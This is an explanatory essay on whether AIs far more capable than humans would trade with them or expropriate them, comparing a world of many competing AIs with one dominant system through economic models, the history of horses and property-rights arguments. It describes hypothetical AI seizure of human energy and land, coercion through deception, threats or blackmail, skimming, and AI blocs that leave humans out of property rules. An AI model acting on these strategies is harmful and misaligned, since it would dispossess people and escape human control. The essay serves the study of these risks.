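# Would AIs Still Trade with Humans? Many Competing AIs versus One Dominant System

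## The trade argument and the difference between many AIs and one

Defenders of the trade argument hold that AIs far more capable than people would gain more by trading with humans than by robbing or replacing them, and that this gain would keep the peace even if the AIs had no concern for human welfare. They draw on David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which a producer who is better at everything can still profit from trading with one who is worse at everything. Critics answer that AIs strong enough to take what they want would not need to trade for it.

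Defenders of the trade argument tend to picture an economy with many AIs that hire, sell to and sue one another, while critics tend to picture one system that has surpassed all the others. The argument may hold with many AIs but fail with one, or it may fail in both cases for different reasons.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, turn the argument into a legal proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They contend that under present law humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disarm or destroy the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would badly harm both. Rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage would let the two sides make many small exchanges over time, which would give each something to lose by fighting. The proposal does not extend to the strongest systems. Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI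 Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that Salib and Goldstein allow that the most capable AIs "may simply not need anything from humans".

A more popular version concerns jobs. The economics writer Noah Smith argues, in Mohseni's summary, that most people may keep well-paid work even if AI is better than them at every task, because the supply of AI is limited. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, built a small web tool that divides work between humans and AIs on this principle. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay that discusses the tool, grants that it illustrates the principle correctly. The arithmetic is sound, but what it implies for the safety of the weaker party is a separate question.

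### Comparative advantage, with numbers

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than anyone else does. Stuart Armstrong's *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI is 2,000 times more efficient at making hamburgers and 500 times more efficient at making videos. But the AI gives up four hamburgers for each video it makes, while the person gives up only one, so the person has the comparative advantage in videos.

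Suppose they swap one video for two hamburgers. The person spends 10,000 joules on the video and receives food that would have taken 20,000. The AI spends 10 joules on the hamburgers and receives a video that would have taken 20, so it saves 10 joules. Any rate between one and four hamburgers per video leaves both better off. The theorem doesn't fix the rate within that range, so Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* separates the existence of gains from trade, which is certain, from their distribution, which is open. The person collects nearly all the gain at 3.9 hamburgers per video, but at 1.1 is hardly better off than when cooking alone.

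The person also owns the 10,000 joules that go into the video. If the AI seizes that energy, it can make 500 videos. Trade gained it 10 joules, enough for half a video, so seizure yields a thousand times as much. If the AI would lose only this one trade by failing, it would do better to try whenever its chance of success was above one in a thousand. Armstrong concludes that comparative advantage adds nothing to human security. An AI will trade on the terms above if it has suitable motives or expects to lose more by seizing the energy than it would gain. Without either guarantee, the gains from trade are too small to stop it.

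Armstrong's figures are deliberately extreme, and he concedes that nations do not behave like his AI. A country rarely has an absolute advantage in everything. Most of the value of an invaded country lies in its infrastructure and population, and an occupier needs time and effort to rebuild the first and win over the second. Wars also damage the winner. All of this reduces the advantage of taking over trading. The thousand-to-one ratio therefore assumes that the AI can seize the resource with almost no effort or damage to itself, and then use it at full efficiency.

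The theorem of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone. Sherrinford, in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, illustrates this with Ricardo's example. Without trade, England needs 220 hours to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. If each country specialises and they swap, both can consume more than they could have made alone. This counts as a gain for both only if each is free to decline and go on as before, which means that each must own itself. Sherrinford then imagines a dictator of England who conquers Portugal and assigns everyone there a job. He would still choose an efficient division of labour, so comparative advantage would still determine who makes the wine, but it would give him no reason to pay the workers. Whether the Portuguese benefit would depend on his preferences, because their alternative to working for him is now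 death instead of self-sufficiency.

The argument about jobs also requires the AI's own capacity to be scarce. Unless an hour of machine time spent on hamburgers is an hour lost to videos, the AI has no reason to hand the videos to anyone else. According to Mohseni, Smith admits an exception here. If people can turn energy into more computing, it could be advantageous to starve humans and build more AI with the energy they would have used. Wages can also fall while people trade freely. Econlib cites a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing that could replicate a worker's skills, so a person's work could buy less each year.

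### What a stronger party can do

In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer describes two ways of making a living: producing things for exchange and appropriating what others have produced. He thought economists had studied only the first. Both respond to scarcity and involve calculation. They also affect each other, since "all choices take place in the shadow of conflict." For example, what a country can get by diplomacy depends on what would happen in a war.

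A party much stronger than its neighbour has more choices than these two. It can trade in the strict sense, where the other side can refuse and keep what it has. It can tax, taking part of what the other makes. It can also command the other's work, take the other's property outright, replace the other's work with its own or with machines, or ignore the other. Armstrong's figures show how much the stronger party's gains differ between these choices. Suppose the person has a million joules of energy a day, enough for a hundred videos, and the AI wants a hundred videos. The tax of thirty videos and the ration of twenty hamburgers are arbitrary, and the calculation assumes that guards and tax collectors use no resources.

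| What the AI does | Its daily gain over no contact | What the person has |
|---|---|---|
| Trade: pays 200 hamburgers for 100 videos | 1,000 joules | 200 hamburgers |
| Tax: takes 30 of the 100 videos | 600 joules | 70 videos |
| Command: takes all 100 videos, hands out 20 hamburgers | 1,900 joules | 20 hamburgers |
| Take: seizes the energy | 1,000,000 joules | nothing |
| Replace: makes its own videos | none | 100 hamburgers, if the energy is still the person's |
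| Ignore: has no dealings with the person | none | 100 hamburgers, if the AI's projects leave the energy alone |

Command yields 900 joules a day more than trade here, so if guarding the person took more energy than that, trade would be better than command. Seizure yields more than five hundred times as much as command, because the person's work is worth very little compared with the energy that sustains it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the trade argument, makes the same point about the European conquest of the Americas in a passage that Sherrinford quotes, saying that the labour of the Native Americans "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on". If the million joules came in a form that only a human body could use, seizure would yield nothing and command would yield the most. The ranking therefore depends largely on whether people are worth more to an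 AI for their work or for the resources they occupy.

The last two rows of the table look harmless because the person still has the energy. But a worker who has depended on wages for years may have no farm to go back to when an AI replaces them. People whom an AI ignores are safe only while it has no use for the land, power and materials they live on.

An AI could command human labour without visible force. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists several ways an AI could get human labour: payment, promises of wealth or health, persuasion through deception or moral appeals, and coercion through threats or blackmail. Someone who works in return for a promise the AI does not intend to keep has agreed to a trade, but the AI is not really trading with them.

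*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models the choice between trade and theft as a game with two moves. An AI that gives no weight to human welfare wants zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc, for a payoff of *E*, or steal it, for a payoff of *S*. Humans can then let a theft pass or punish it, and punishment leaves the AI with a loss of *P*. Stealing saves the purchase price, so *S* is larger than *E*, and *E* is larger than −*P*. The AI buys only if it expects humans to punish theft, and humans will punish only if doing so costs them less than losing the zinc. Neither condition depends on comparative advantage. Thompson then removes punishment from the game and asks whether something else could prevent theft, such as rival AIs to which people could flee, or a ruler's long-run stake in what its subjects produce.

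### Baseline, disagreement point and independence

Whether humans do well out of a bargain depends on what one compares it with. Mohseni builds a formal model around two comparisons that writers on the subject often merge. (He speaks of an AI's preferences only as a summary of what it reliably does, without any claim about its inner states.)

A party's *no-contact baseline* is how well off it would be if the other party did not exist. For the person in the table, it is 100 hamburgers a day.

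The *disagreement point* is what a party gets if bargaining fails. If the AI will use up half of the person's energy supply unless the two reach a deal, the person's disagreement point is 50 hamburgers.

That person would accept a contract for 60 hamburgers. Both sides would sign it willingly and keep to it, but the person would still be worse off than if the AI had never existed. In John Nash's model of bargaining, the parties settle where the product of their gains over their disagreement points, meaning what each would have without a deal, is largest. Lowering one side's disagreement point therefore worsens its terms, even if no one carries out a threat. An AI can do this to people legally and without violence by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Ricardo's theorem covers the special case in which the two measures coincide, because a country that declines to trade keeps everything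 it had.

Mohseni's other central quantity is the AI's *independence from humans* (θ), the fraction of its full output that it could produce without their cooperation. At θ = 0.95, an AI economy that lost every human worker and institution would still produce 95 per cent of its full output.

This number limits how much an AI that doesn't care about people would give them. Let κ stand for the AI's output per unit of resources, and let humans receive a share *x* of all resources in return for their cooperation. The AI then produces κ(1 − *x*). If it keeps everything and works without human help, it produces κθ. It gains from the trade only if κ(1 − *x*) is greater than κθ, which means *x* must be less than 1 − θ. The limit is therefore zero when θ = 1 and 5 per cent of resources when θ = 0.95. With a limit of 5 per cent, no deal suits both sides if people need 8 per cent to live as well as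 they did before AI, but a deal is still possible if AI has made human farms and homes so productive that 2 per cent is enough.

Capability, κ, cancels out of the inequality, so a more powerful AI is no less willing to give people the share they need unless its power also makes it more independent. Comparative advantage guarantees only that people add something to the AI's output, so that θ is below 1, but their welfare depends on whether they add more than the share they need. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that independence will rise with capability, and he grants that new tasks for humans might keep appearing.

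The calculation also depends on what the AI could get without a deal, and this is where the number of AIs matters. Mohseni assumes the AI could take everything without losing anything in a conflict. That may be fair for an AI that faces no opposition, but it is much less obviously fair when the AI is surrounded by others of equal strength, each with its own view of who should get the humans' land and power plants.

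### Many powers, one power and a bloc

A *multipolar world* contains several independent AIs, or human powers backed by AI, none of which can overrule the rest. In a *unipolar world*, one decision-maker can overrule all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls this a singleton and defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He says this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Control of territory matters for trade because a party that decides who holds which land also decides what a human seller can keep after refusing an offer.

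The definition of a singleton covers a world dictatorship, but also a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise went unnoticed. A singleton can contain many agents who pursue separate goals. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. The number of AIs therefore does not determine whether a world is unipolar or multipolar, since a million AIs could be under one enforceable authority and a world with only two would be multipolar if they were evenly matched.

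Bostrom also describes singletons that arise without conquest. All sufficiently advanced agents might come to hold the same basic values, or a moral code might spread because its followers favour one another and outsiders benefit from joining. An *AI bloc* is a more modest arrangement in which several AIs coordinate well enough to deal with humans as one party. Its members could compete over everything else and still set a single price for human work, so a person selling videos would in effect have only one buyer.

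Opinions differ on which world is more likely. Bostrom thought in 2006 that life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats it as hard to predict whether there will be one dominant AI or many. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi puts the chance of a runaway in which AI software rapidly improves itself at only 5 to 10 per cent. Earlier writers expected a single system to pull ahead of everyone through such a runaway.

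Carlsmith points out that in a multipolar world, many AIs could shut humans out of power as thoroughly as a single AI could. He compares the human position with that of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or institution rules it. If nearly all the most capable systems sought power in ways their makers did not intend, and if those systems drove most economic and technical growth, he would consider the human position tenuous however evenly the systems shared power among themselves. He treats the analogy with some caution, because people will shape many features of the AIs they build, whereas chimpanzees had no hand in shaping humans. Still, the comparison shows that a balance of power among the strong does not benefit the weak unless some mechanism extends it to them.

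### Three claims

Writers who expect many AIs to be good for humans rely on two such mechanisms, and they usually add a claim about what happens when there is only one AI. The three claims need separate tests:

1. *Rivals bid for humans.* Several AIs that want what people supply will compete for it, and the competition will raise what people receive.
2. *Rivals need rules that also cover humans.* AIs that must live with one another need secure property, and they cannot rob humans without making their own holdings less safe.
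3. *A lone power needs neither.* A single dominant system has no competitor for human work and no equal whose trust it must keep, so it has no reason to pay.

Only the first claim depends on someone wanting human work. Assadi expects the rules to protect people even when their labour is completely obsolete and they live off what they own. Bidding could therefore be fierce for a few skills while people without them found no work, and property rights could be secure in a world with no jobs. Against the second claim, *On owning galaxies* argues that AIs could recognise one another's property and leave humans out of the agreement, so that the rules would protect only the AIs in it.

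Assadi accepts the third claim about property, because with only one agent that matters, there is no coordination problem for property to solve. Thompson rejects the conclusion that such an agent would take everything people have. If an AI depends partly on human output and cares enough about future income, he argues, it would lose by ruining the people who produce that output, so it would tax them instead.

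## What rivalry between AIs would do for humans

Rivalry could help people in two ways. An AI that robs its workers may lose them to another AI, and several AIs that want the same workers may bid up their pay. Thompson models the first effect and Mohseni the second. Their results differ mainly because Thompson's AIs can take things without consent, while Mohseni's bidders must make offers that people accept.

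### Punishment and flight

Thompson starts from the zinc game described earlier, in which an AI buys zinc if humans would lose less by punishing theft than by letting the zinc go, and steals it otherwise. The punishments he considers include fines, caps on electricity and computing, and loss of internet access. Even where these work, an AI could keep taking things that aren't worth fighting over, much as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. In this argument, whether AIs pay depends on whether the law can reach them, not on how many there are.

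He then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong neighbours. Each AI can take from the people in its own area but not from another AI. People cannot fight, but they can move part of their zinc production into a rival's area. The AI can now also skim, taking some of the zinc without payment but leaving enough that people stay. The game repeats forever, and people follow a fixed rule of leaving for good if the AI ever takes everything.

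Let *S* be what the AI gains in a period when it takes everything, *T* what it gains each period from skimming, and *s* what it can still collect each period after people have fled. Its discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it values next period's gains against today's. Skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ). Taking everything is worth *S* now and *s* in every later period, or *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). If we multiply both by (1 − δ) and rearrange, skimming is at least as good when

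δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is what the AI forgoes today by taking less than everything. The left-hand side is the discounted loss from driving people away. With *S* = 100, *T* = 60 and *s* = 20, the condition becomes 80δ ≥ 40, so the AI skims if δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, skimming is worth 600 and taking everything is worth 280. At δ = 0.4, skimming is worth 100 and taking everything is worth about 113, so an AI this impatient would take everything and let people leave.

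Thompson accurately calls the result a "market for theft", since the AI in this version never trades. He ranks its payoffs *S* > *T* > *s* > *E*, where *E* is the payoff from buying zinc at the market price. In the example, *E* would have to be below 20. If *E* were 10, an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would value honest trade at 100, which is less than it would get from plundering everyone and then living off whoever stayed behind. This ranking is a strong assumption. If nearly everyone could leave, *s* would fall towards zero and buying would be better than being deserted. Even then, the AI would not need to buy as long as people tolerated skimming, which they do here because the rivals skim too.

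How much protection people get depends on how lenient the rivals are. If every AI took everything, there would be no point in moving. If skimming costs people 60 a period and moving to the neighbour would cost them 70, the local AI could raise its take almost to 70 before anyone left. Thompson says a rival might take less because it has little use for zinc, is more benevolent or has a comparative advantage in stealing. He doesn't derive this leniency from competition.

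The threat of flight also protects only what people can carry with them. Suppose the AI mainly wants ore that is still in the ground, and losing the miners reduces its later collections only from 100 to 90. The condition becomes 10δ ≥ 40, which no discount factor can satisfy. Rivalry therefore gives some protection to an engineer valued for her skill but almost none to a farmer whose land is what the AI wants. Armstrong's AI, which could gain a thousand times as much from a person's energy as from trading with them, would let the person flee and keep the energy. The threat of flight also disappears if the AIs agree to turn newcomers away. Thompson derives the same inequality for a lone AI, with discouraged workers in place of people who leave.

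So his model supports a claim about limits on theft, but it gives no reason to expect that humans would earn wages. Showing that would require a model in which the AIs have to pay.

### Bidding for a human partner

Mohseni's model has already supplied one limit. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most a share 1 − θ of all resources, where θ is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without them. He adds two thresholds. The share x̄ is what it takes to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If people receive less, they stop contributing, and the AI's productivity drops to θ of its full level. The share xₕ is what people need to be as well off as they were before AI. A deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if there is a share above both thresholds and below 1 − θ, which requires

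θ < 1 − max(x̄, xₕ).

Suppose human welfare from a share *x* of resources is 1 − e^(−5*x*). Each additional unit of resources adds less welfare than the last, and the 5 means that AI has made people's resources five times as productive. Before AI, people had all the resources at a productivity of 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or 0.63. They now need only a fifth of the resources to reach the same level, so xₕ = 0.2. Suppose also that x̄ = 0.1 and that people would lose half of their pre-AI welfare if bargaining broke down, leaving them with 0.32. Both sides can then gain from a deal only if θ is below 0.8.

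A single AI with as much bargaining power as the model allows would give people just enough to keep them working, or match what they would get without a deal if that is more. Bargaining power here stands for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. In the example, a 10 per cent share is enough to keep people working and gives them a welfare of 0.39. They accept because they would get only 0.32 without a deal. Their welfare would still be 0.39 even if the AI depended on them completely (θ = 0).

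The outcome changes when two or more AIs bid for the human population. Mohseni assumes that people can work with only one of them. As fractions of full output, the winner keeps 1 − *x* after giving people *x*, and a loser working alone produces θ. An outbid AI would gain by raising its offer as long as 1 − *x* exceeds θ, so the bids rise to 1 − θ. People then receive the whole value of their cooperation, and the winner is no better off than the losers.

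| Independence from humans (θ) | Most an AI would give | Human welfare with rival AIs | Human welfare with one AI at full bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 0.70 | 30% | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 0.85 | 15% | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | 5% | no deal (0.32) | no deal (0.32) |

At θ = 0.5, people are much better off than before AI if AIs compete for them, and much worse off if one AI dictates terms. At θ = 0.85 rivalry still helps, but even the highest bids the AIs can make leave people below the pre-AI level of 0.63. Above θ = 0.9 the highest possible bid would be less than the 10 per cent that keeps people working, so no AI would bid. Adding a third or a hundredth bidder would change nothing, because the value of human cooperation limits the bids and the number of bidders only affects how close they come to that limit.

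The last column is an extreme case, which results more from the AI's bargaining power than from its being alone. If a single AI had only as much bargaining power as the human side, the same formulas would give people about 24 per cent of resources at θ = 0.5, for a welfare of 0.70, which is above the pre-AI level. At θ = 0.7 their welfare would be 0.58, which is below the pre-AI level, whereas bidding would have given them 0.78. A lone AI could therefore be tolerable while it needed people a great deal, but people would start losing out earlier than with rival AIs.

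Mohseni also ran the single-AI model at 16,384 parameter combinations. In 62.3 per cent of them, some share would have left both sides better off than without each other. Bargaining with an AI that doesn't care about people produced such a share in only 36.8 per cent, and he attributes the difference to the AI's bargaining power. In the other quarter or so of combinations where such a share existed, bidding would also have lifted people above their pre-AI level, though the winning AI would have gained nothing. These percentages depend, as he says, on the parameter ranges he chose, so they are not estimates of how likely either outcome is.

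The bidding result assumes that the human population sells its cooperation as a single party and that the AIs that lose the auction leave the winner's partners alone. If a loser could raid those partners, people would again face Thompson's skimmers, and a promised share of 50 per cent would be worth only the part the winner could defend.

### What would keep human work in demand

Since bidding cannot raise the price above 1 − θ, the trade argument depends on θ staying well below 1. Smith (2026), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a repost of a 2024 essay, offers the scarcity of computing as a reason it would. Suppose an hour of an AI's work as a doctor is worth $1,000 and an hour of a human doctor's work is worth $200. If the same computing could do $2,000 of electrical engineering in that hour, moving it into medicine would lose $1,000. It is better to leave the AI in engineering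 and let the human see the patient, even though her hour of medical work is worth a fifth as much as the AI's.

Falling computing prices alone would not remove the need to choose which work to give AIs. Readers often object that computing will become too cheap for this choice to matter. Smith answers that cheaper computing makes society richer and a richer society wants more from its AIs, so every hour of machine time will still have some better use than the work people could do. That work might still pay people less than they need.

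Smith says that good jobs are possible, not guaranteed. His main worry is the exception mentioned earlier, that AI owners might outbid people for energy to make more computing. He doubts this will happen, partly because chip factories are so hard to build. Their cost doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be limiting computing. He also expects governments to step in, and in the repost he describes his essay as an argument for some limit on the land and energy that data centres can use. That would depend on governments being able to enforce the limit. He assumes throughout that humans own the AIs, and he lists AIs gaining ownership of themselves among the things that could go wrong.

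Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what a competitive economy would pay people in the long run. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin treat his model as a formal version of the argument that a superhuman AI would still find it worth trading with humans, which they compare to people trading with ants. In the model, computing can do any job, but each job takes a certain amount of it, and the total supply is finite and growing. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or doing science, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. Growth eventually stalls without more bottleneck work but can continue without more supplementary work.

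Restrepo explains why humans would not have any kind of bottleneck work to themselves, even where they have the comparative advantage. If only people did one kind, its quantity would stay fixed while everything done by computing expanded, and the shortage would soon hold back the whole economy. So computing is used in every kind of bottleneck work. This is consistent with Ricardo, whose two-country example requires only one country to specialise. When one country is very large, it makes both goods, and its own costs set the relative price.

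The cost of replacing a worker with computing puts a ceiling on pay. Suppose that replicating an hour of a lawyer's work would take 50 units of computing, and that each unit could produce $2 of output elsewhere. Hiring her for that hour saves $100 of computing, so no employer will pay her more than that, and competition between employers pushes her wage up to it. If the supply of computing then grows a hundredfold, output grows roughly as much, but her hour is still worth $100. Wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income tends towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of up to 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, eight billion brains would perform at most about 10^28, while the estimates he cites suggest that computing might eventually reach 10^54.

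Some supplementary work may never be automated. Fortune (2026) summed this up by saying that most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing. That would preserve familiar jobs but not high pay. Such work stays unautomated because enough people already do it to keep wages below the cost of the computing needed to replace them.

Even with a ceiling on wages, people could earn more than they do now. Restrepo shows that if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages cannot fall below their level before AI. Suppose one worker in a hundred moved to a zone without AI and revived the old economy there. They would produce what they used to earn. A competitive economy already puts people where they produce most, so workers must earn at least that much outside the zone. This is a better defence of the trade argument than Smith's, because it compares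 people's pay with what they had before. But the defence fails if the zone also needs land and energy, which it would have to buy in competition with the AI economy. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, because AI would also expand the supply of land and energy, and he shows that wages and rents combined would still rise.

A person who owns no land receives only the wages, and Armstrong's example of hamburgers and videos shows how much that could matter. If many AIs bid for a person's video, the price rises to four hamburgers, which is what an AI would spend to make the video itself, so the person collects the whole gain from trade. But making a video takes a person 10,000 joules, and the AIs will bid 2,000 hamburgers for that energy because they could make that many with it. Someone who owns the energy would do far better to sell it than to work, while someone who has to buy it would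 spend 2,000 hamburgers to earn four. Rivalry between AIs raises the price of human work, but also of whatever humans and AIs both use.

### Competition among humans

Restrepo's employers compete for workers, but people also compete for employers, and Mohseni shows that this alone can undo people's bargaining position. Suppose an AI needs something that several identical groups of people can supply, and it needs only one of the groups. Each group names the payment it requires. If the chosen group asks for more than it would get without a deal, another group can ask for slightly less and take its place. The undercutting continues until the winner receives only what it would have had anyway, which is 0.32 in the earlier example. This holds no matter how much the AI needs the input. If there are plenty of electricians, an AI that can't function without them might still pay them almost nothing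 extra.

His result concerns one buyer, and rival AIs would change it only if there were enough of them. If three AIs each needed a town of electricians and only two towns existed, the AIs would bid against one another. With two AIs and three towns, the town without a contract would undercut the others. The outcome depends on whether buyers or sellers are scarce, and ordinary work has billions of possible sellers. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* criticizes the trade argument on similar grounds, saying that comparative advantage could survive in a handful of leftover tasks at a fraction of present wages.

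People could respond by selling together, as a trade union does. Mohseni mentions a coalition of suppliers as one way to hold a chokepoint, by which he means control of something the AI cannot get elsewhere. But if computing and robots could do the wiring, Restrepo's ceiling would still limit what a union of every electrician on Earth could charge. To charge more, the coalition would have to control something that machines cannot yet replace.

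Such positions may not last. In Restrepo's model, workers whose job cannot yet be automated earn a premium if growth depends on the job, and they lose it when the last of their tasks becomes automatable. If a shortage of computing delays automation, their wages move gradually. If automation is delayed because no one knows how to automate the task, their wages fall suddenly when someone finds out. Smith points to a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh with a similar drop at the very end, when human labour stops complementing machines and becomes a poor substitute for them. People could therefore be earning high pay from rival AIs shortly before their bargaining position collapsed, with little sign in their pay that this was coming.

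A lasting chokepoint would mainly benefit whoever held it. Mohseni works through a case in which 5 per cent of the population controls something the AI depends on, such as the supply chain for computing. This group stays above its pre-AI level until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI gives no weight to human welfare. Everyone else falls below theirs at a much lower θ. At θ = 0.5, they stay above it only if the AI puts a weight of at least 0.81 on their welfare, where 1 means it cares about nothing else. The groups differ because he assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. With the small group's advantages, the majority would need no such concern from the AI at θ = 0.5. But his assumptions are reasonable for people who can replace one another.

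### The American horse

The decline of horses in the United States is evidence against the idea that competing employers protect those who work for them. Millions of farms and haulage firms used horses, and no one could have set a single price for their work. Yet the number of horses and mules in the country fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to fewer than 3.4 million in 1958.

For a long time, new technology helped horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how canals and other inventions multiplied what a horse could do, and how new tasks appeared elsewhere after railways took over some of the old ones. An economist in 1900 could reasonably have argued that machines create work for horses, and a 1915 tractor sales booklet still said that farmers would always have to keep some. But the internal combustion engine replaced horses in nearly everything at once.

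Horses were expensive to keep, mostly because the resources they used had other valuable uses. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that growing feed for horses took up some 93 million acres of American cropland in 1915, the peak year. Smith puts less weight on feed, which was getting cheaper, than on city land for stables and the human time that horses required. Either way, a horse was worth keeping only if its work was worth more than those resources were in another use. A horse that did a dollar's worth of work a day and cost a dollar and a half to keep was not worth buying, whether there was one possible buyer or a thousand. This is Mohseni's ceiling again, and here employers no longer needed the horse because they had the engine.

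Horses differ from human workers in several ways, and not all of the differences favor people. As *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, horses never chose to trade with their owners and could not opt out, so Ricardo's theorem did not apply to them. When employers bid against one another for horses, the money went to the owners. The history of horses is therefore weak evidence about whether bidding would raise human pay while human work was still in demand, but much better evidence that demand can collapse while there are still plenty of bidders. People, unlike horses, have the right to refuse work, but that right is of little use once no one is offering any.

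Owners also decided how many foals to breed, so the population fell along with the demand for work. *The demographics of the U.S. equine population* (Kilby, 2007) put the number of horses at about ten million again, when most owners kept them for riding. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and lower wages would not make their numbers dwindle. They also vote, and Smith expects governments to protect them from being priced out of energy. Horses had no such protection, but people would have it only for as long as AIs had to obey governments.

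The most important difference between people and horses is that people can own things. The 93 million acres came to three or four acres per animal, and tractors freed that land for other crops. A horse with legal title to its acres could have leased them to the farmer who had replaced it with a tractor, and lived on the rent without working, as long as the farmer respected the title.

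## Property rules shared by many AIs

If AIs no longer want human work, people will have to live on what they own, which they can do only if far stronger AIs respect human property rights. In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) thinks they could, because AIs will need law to keep the peace among themselves. Two dozen experts at a workshop he attended had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, but Hanson thought law mattered more. He argues that someone forced to leave their country would look for a new one that had a use for their skills, sold things they liked cheaply and kept theft and violence in check, rather than compare countries by their answers to a values survey.

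As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson would want them to be as capable and law-abiding as possible, because such robots make the best partners. Later, when people have few skills to sell, he compares them to retirees choosing a country to live in, who need the locals to respect their property but no longer need them to want their work. He expects people to do well if robots deal with them under the same law that robots use among themselves. He thinks humanity's "retirement income" should buy a comfortable place in such a rich world.

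Hanson explains why he expects a single law in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, which he wrote the next day for readers who kept asking why robots would not simply exterminate people. If short people killed all the tall people tonight, blond people might be next week's victims, because a second attack would be easier to organise than the first. Nearly everyone would therefore have something to fear. Organising an attack also takes a lot of effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. A group that mixes with the rest of society would hear of the plan early, retaliate, and suggest other victims. Hanson concludes that robots who gain power gradually and lawfully would have no more reason to exterminate humans than people now have to exterminate retirees.

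*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that largely comes round to Hanson's view, points out, however, that the safety of retirees is poor evidence for the power of law, because people's sympathy for them would protect them too. It suggests looking instead at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals or hated minorities. It guesses that they fare much better than they would without law, but offers no systematic evidence.

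The title of Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* also raises the question of why people must choose between law and values. He answers that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that an AI that wanted people to do well would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. That seems right, but law would still matter if nobody could be sure of building such an AI.

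### The argument step by step

Assadi's version of the argument, last edited in January 2026, has six steps:

1. There will be many AIs, and none will be able to overpower all the others.
2. These AIs will own property and want to keep it.
3. They will need secure property in order to work, invest and trade with one another.
4. They will keep the property rules of the human economy, because everyone already knows them and switching to others would be costly.
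5. If AIs expropriated humans, meaning that they took human property without consent or payment, each AI would become less sure of its own.
6. The AIs would expect to lose more from this insecurity than they could gain by taking what humans own.

None of the steps requires AIs to want human work. Assadi illustrates the last two steps with Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. They care about Alaskans to some extent, but he thinks they hold back mainly because seizing the property would make everyone else fear being next, and people stop producing what they expect to lose.

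Assadi's historical example is War Communism, the policy of 1918 to 1921 under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned grain and banned private trade. He told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, in the episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people.

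Russia was also fighting a civil war in those years, just after a world war, and the figures don't separate the effects of the policy from those of the fighting. The Bolsheviks also took grain from the peasants who grew it, so the peasants had good reason to grow less, whereas humans living on rent from an AI economy would not be producing anything. A closer comparison would be a government that seized the estates of absentee landlords and left the tenants' crops alone. War Communism is good evidence that AIs would need secure property among themselves, but it is little help in judging whether they would have to extend it to people who produce nothing.

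Assadi bases his case for including humans on the idea of a focal point. Two people who must meet in a strange city, and cannot call each other, may both go to the main station because each expects the other to think of it. Similarly, existing property titles settle who owns what without a fight because everyone already expects others to follow them. An AI can benefit from this without liking humans, trading with them or sharing their instincts. Assadi notes that hunter-gatherers tend to ridicule, ostracise and sometimes kill a skilled hunter who keeps his catch to himself, so secure private property can hardly be an inborn human value. He thinks even an AI that wanted only paperclips might prefer to earn money and buy them if it could not win a revolution on its own.

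He expects AIs to enter the human property system gradually. They are already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so they will spend a long period working alongside people and building up assets under human law. But AIs currently have no property or savings to protect, so he proposes giving property rights to those whose goals persist from one situation to another.

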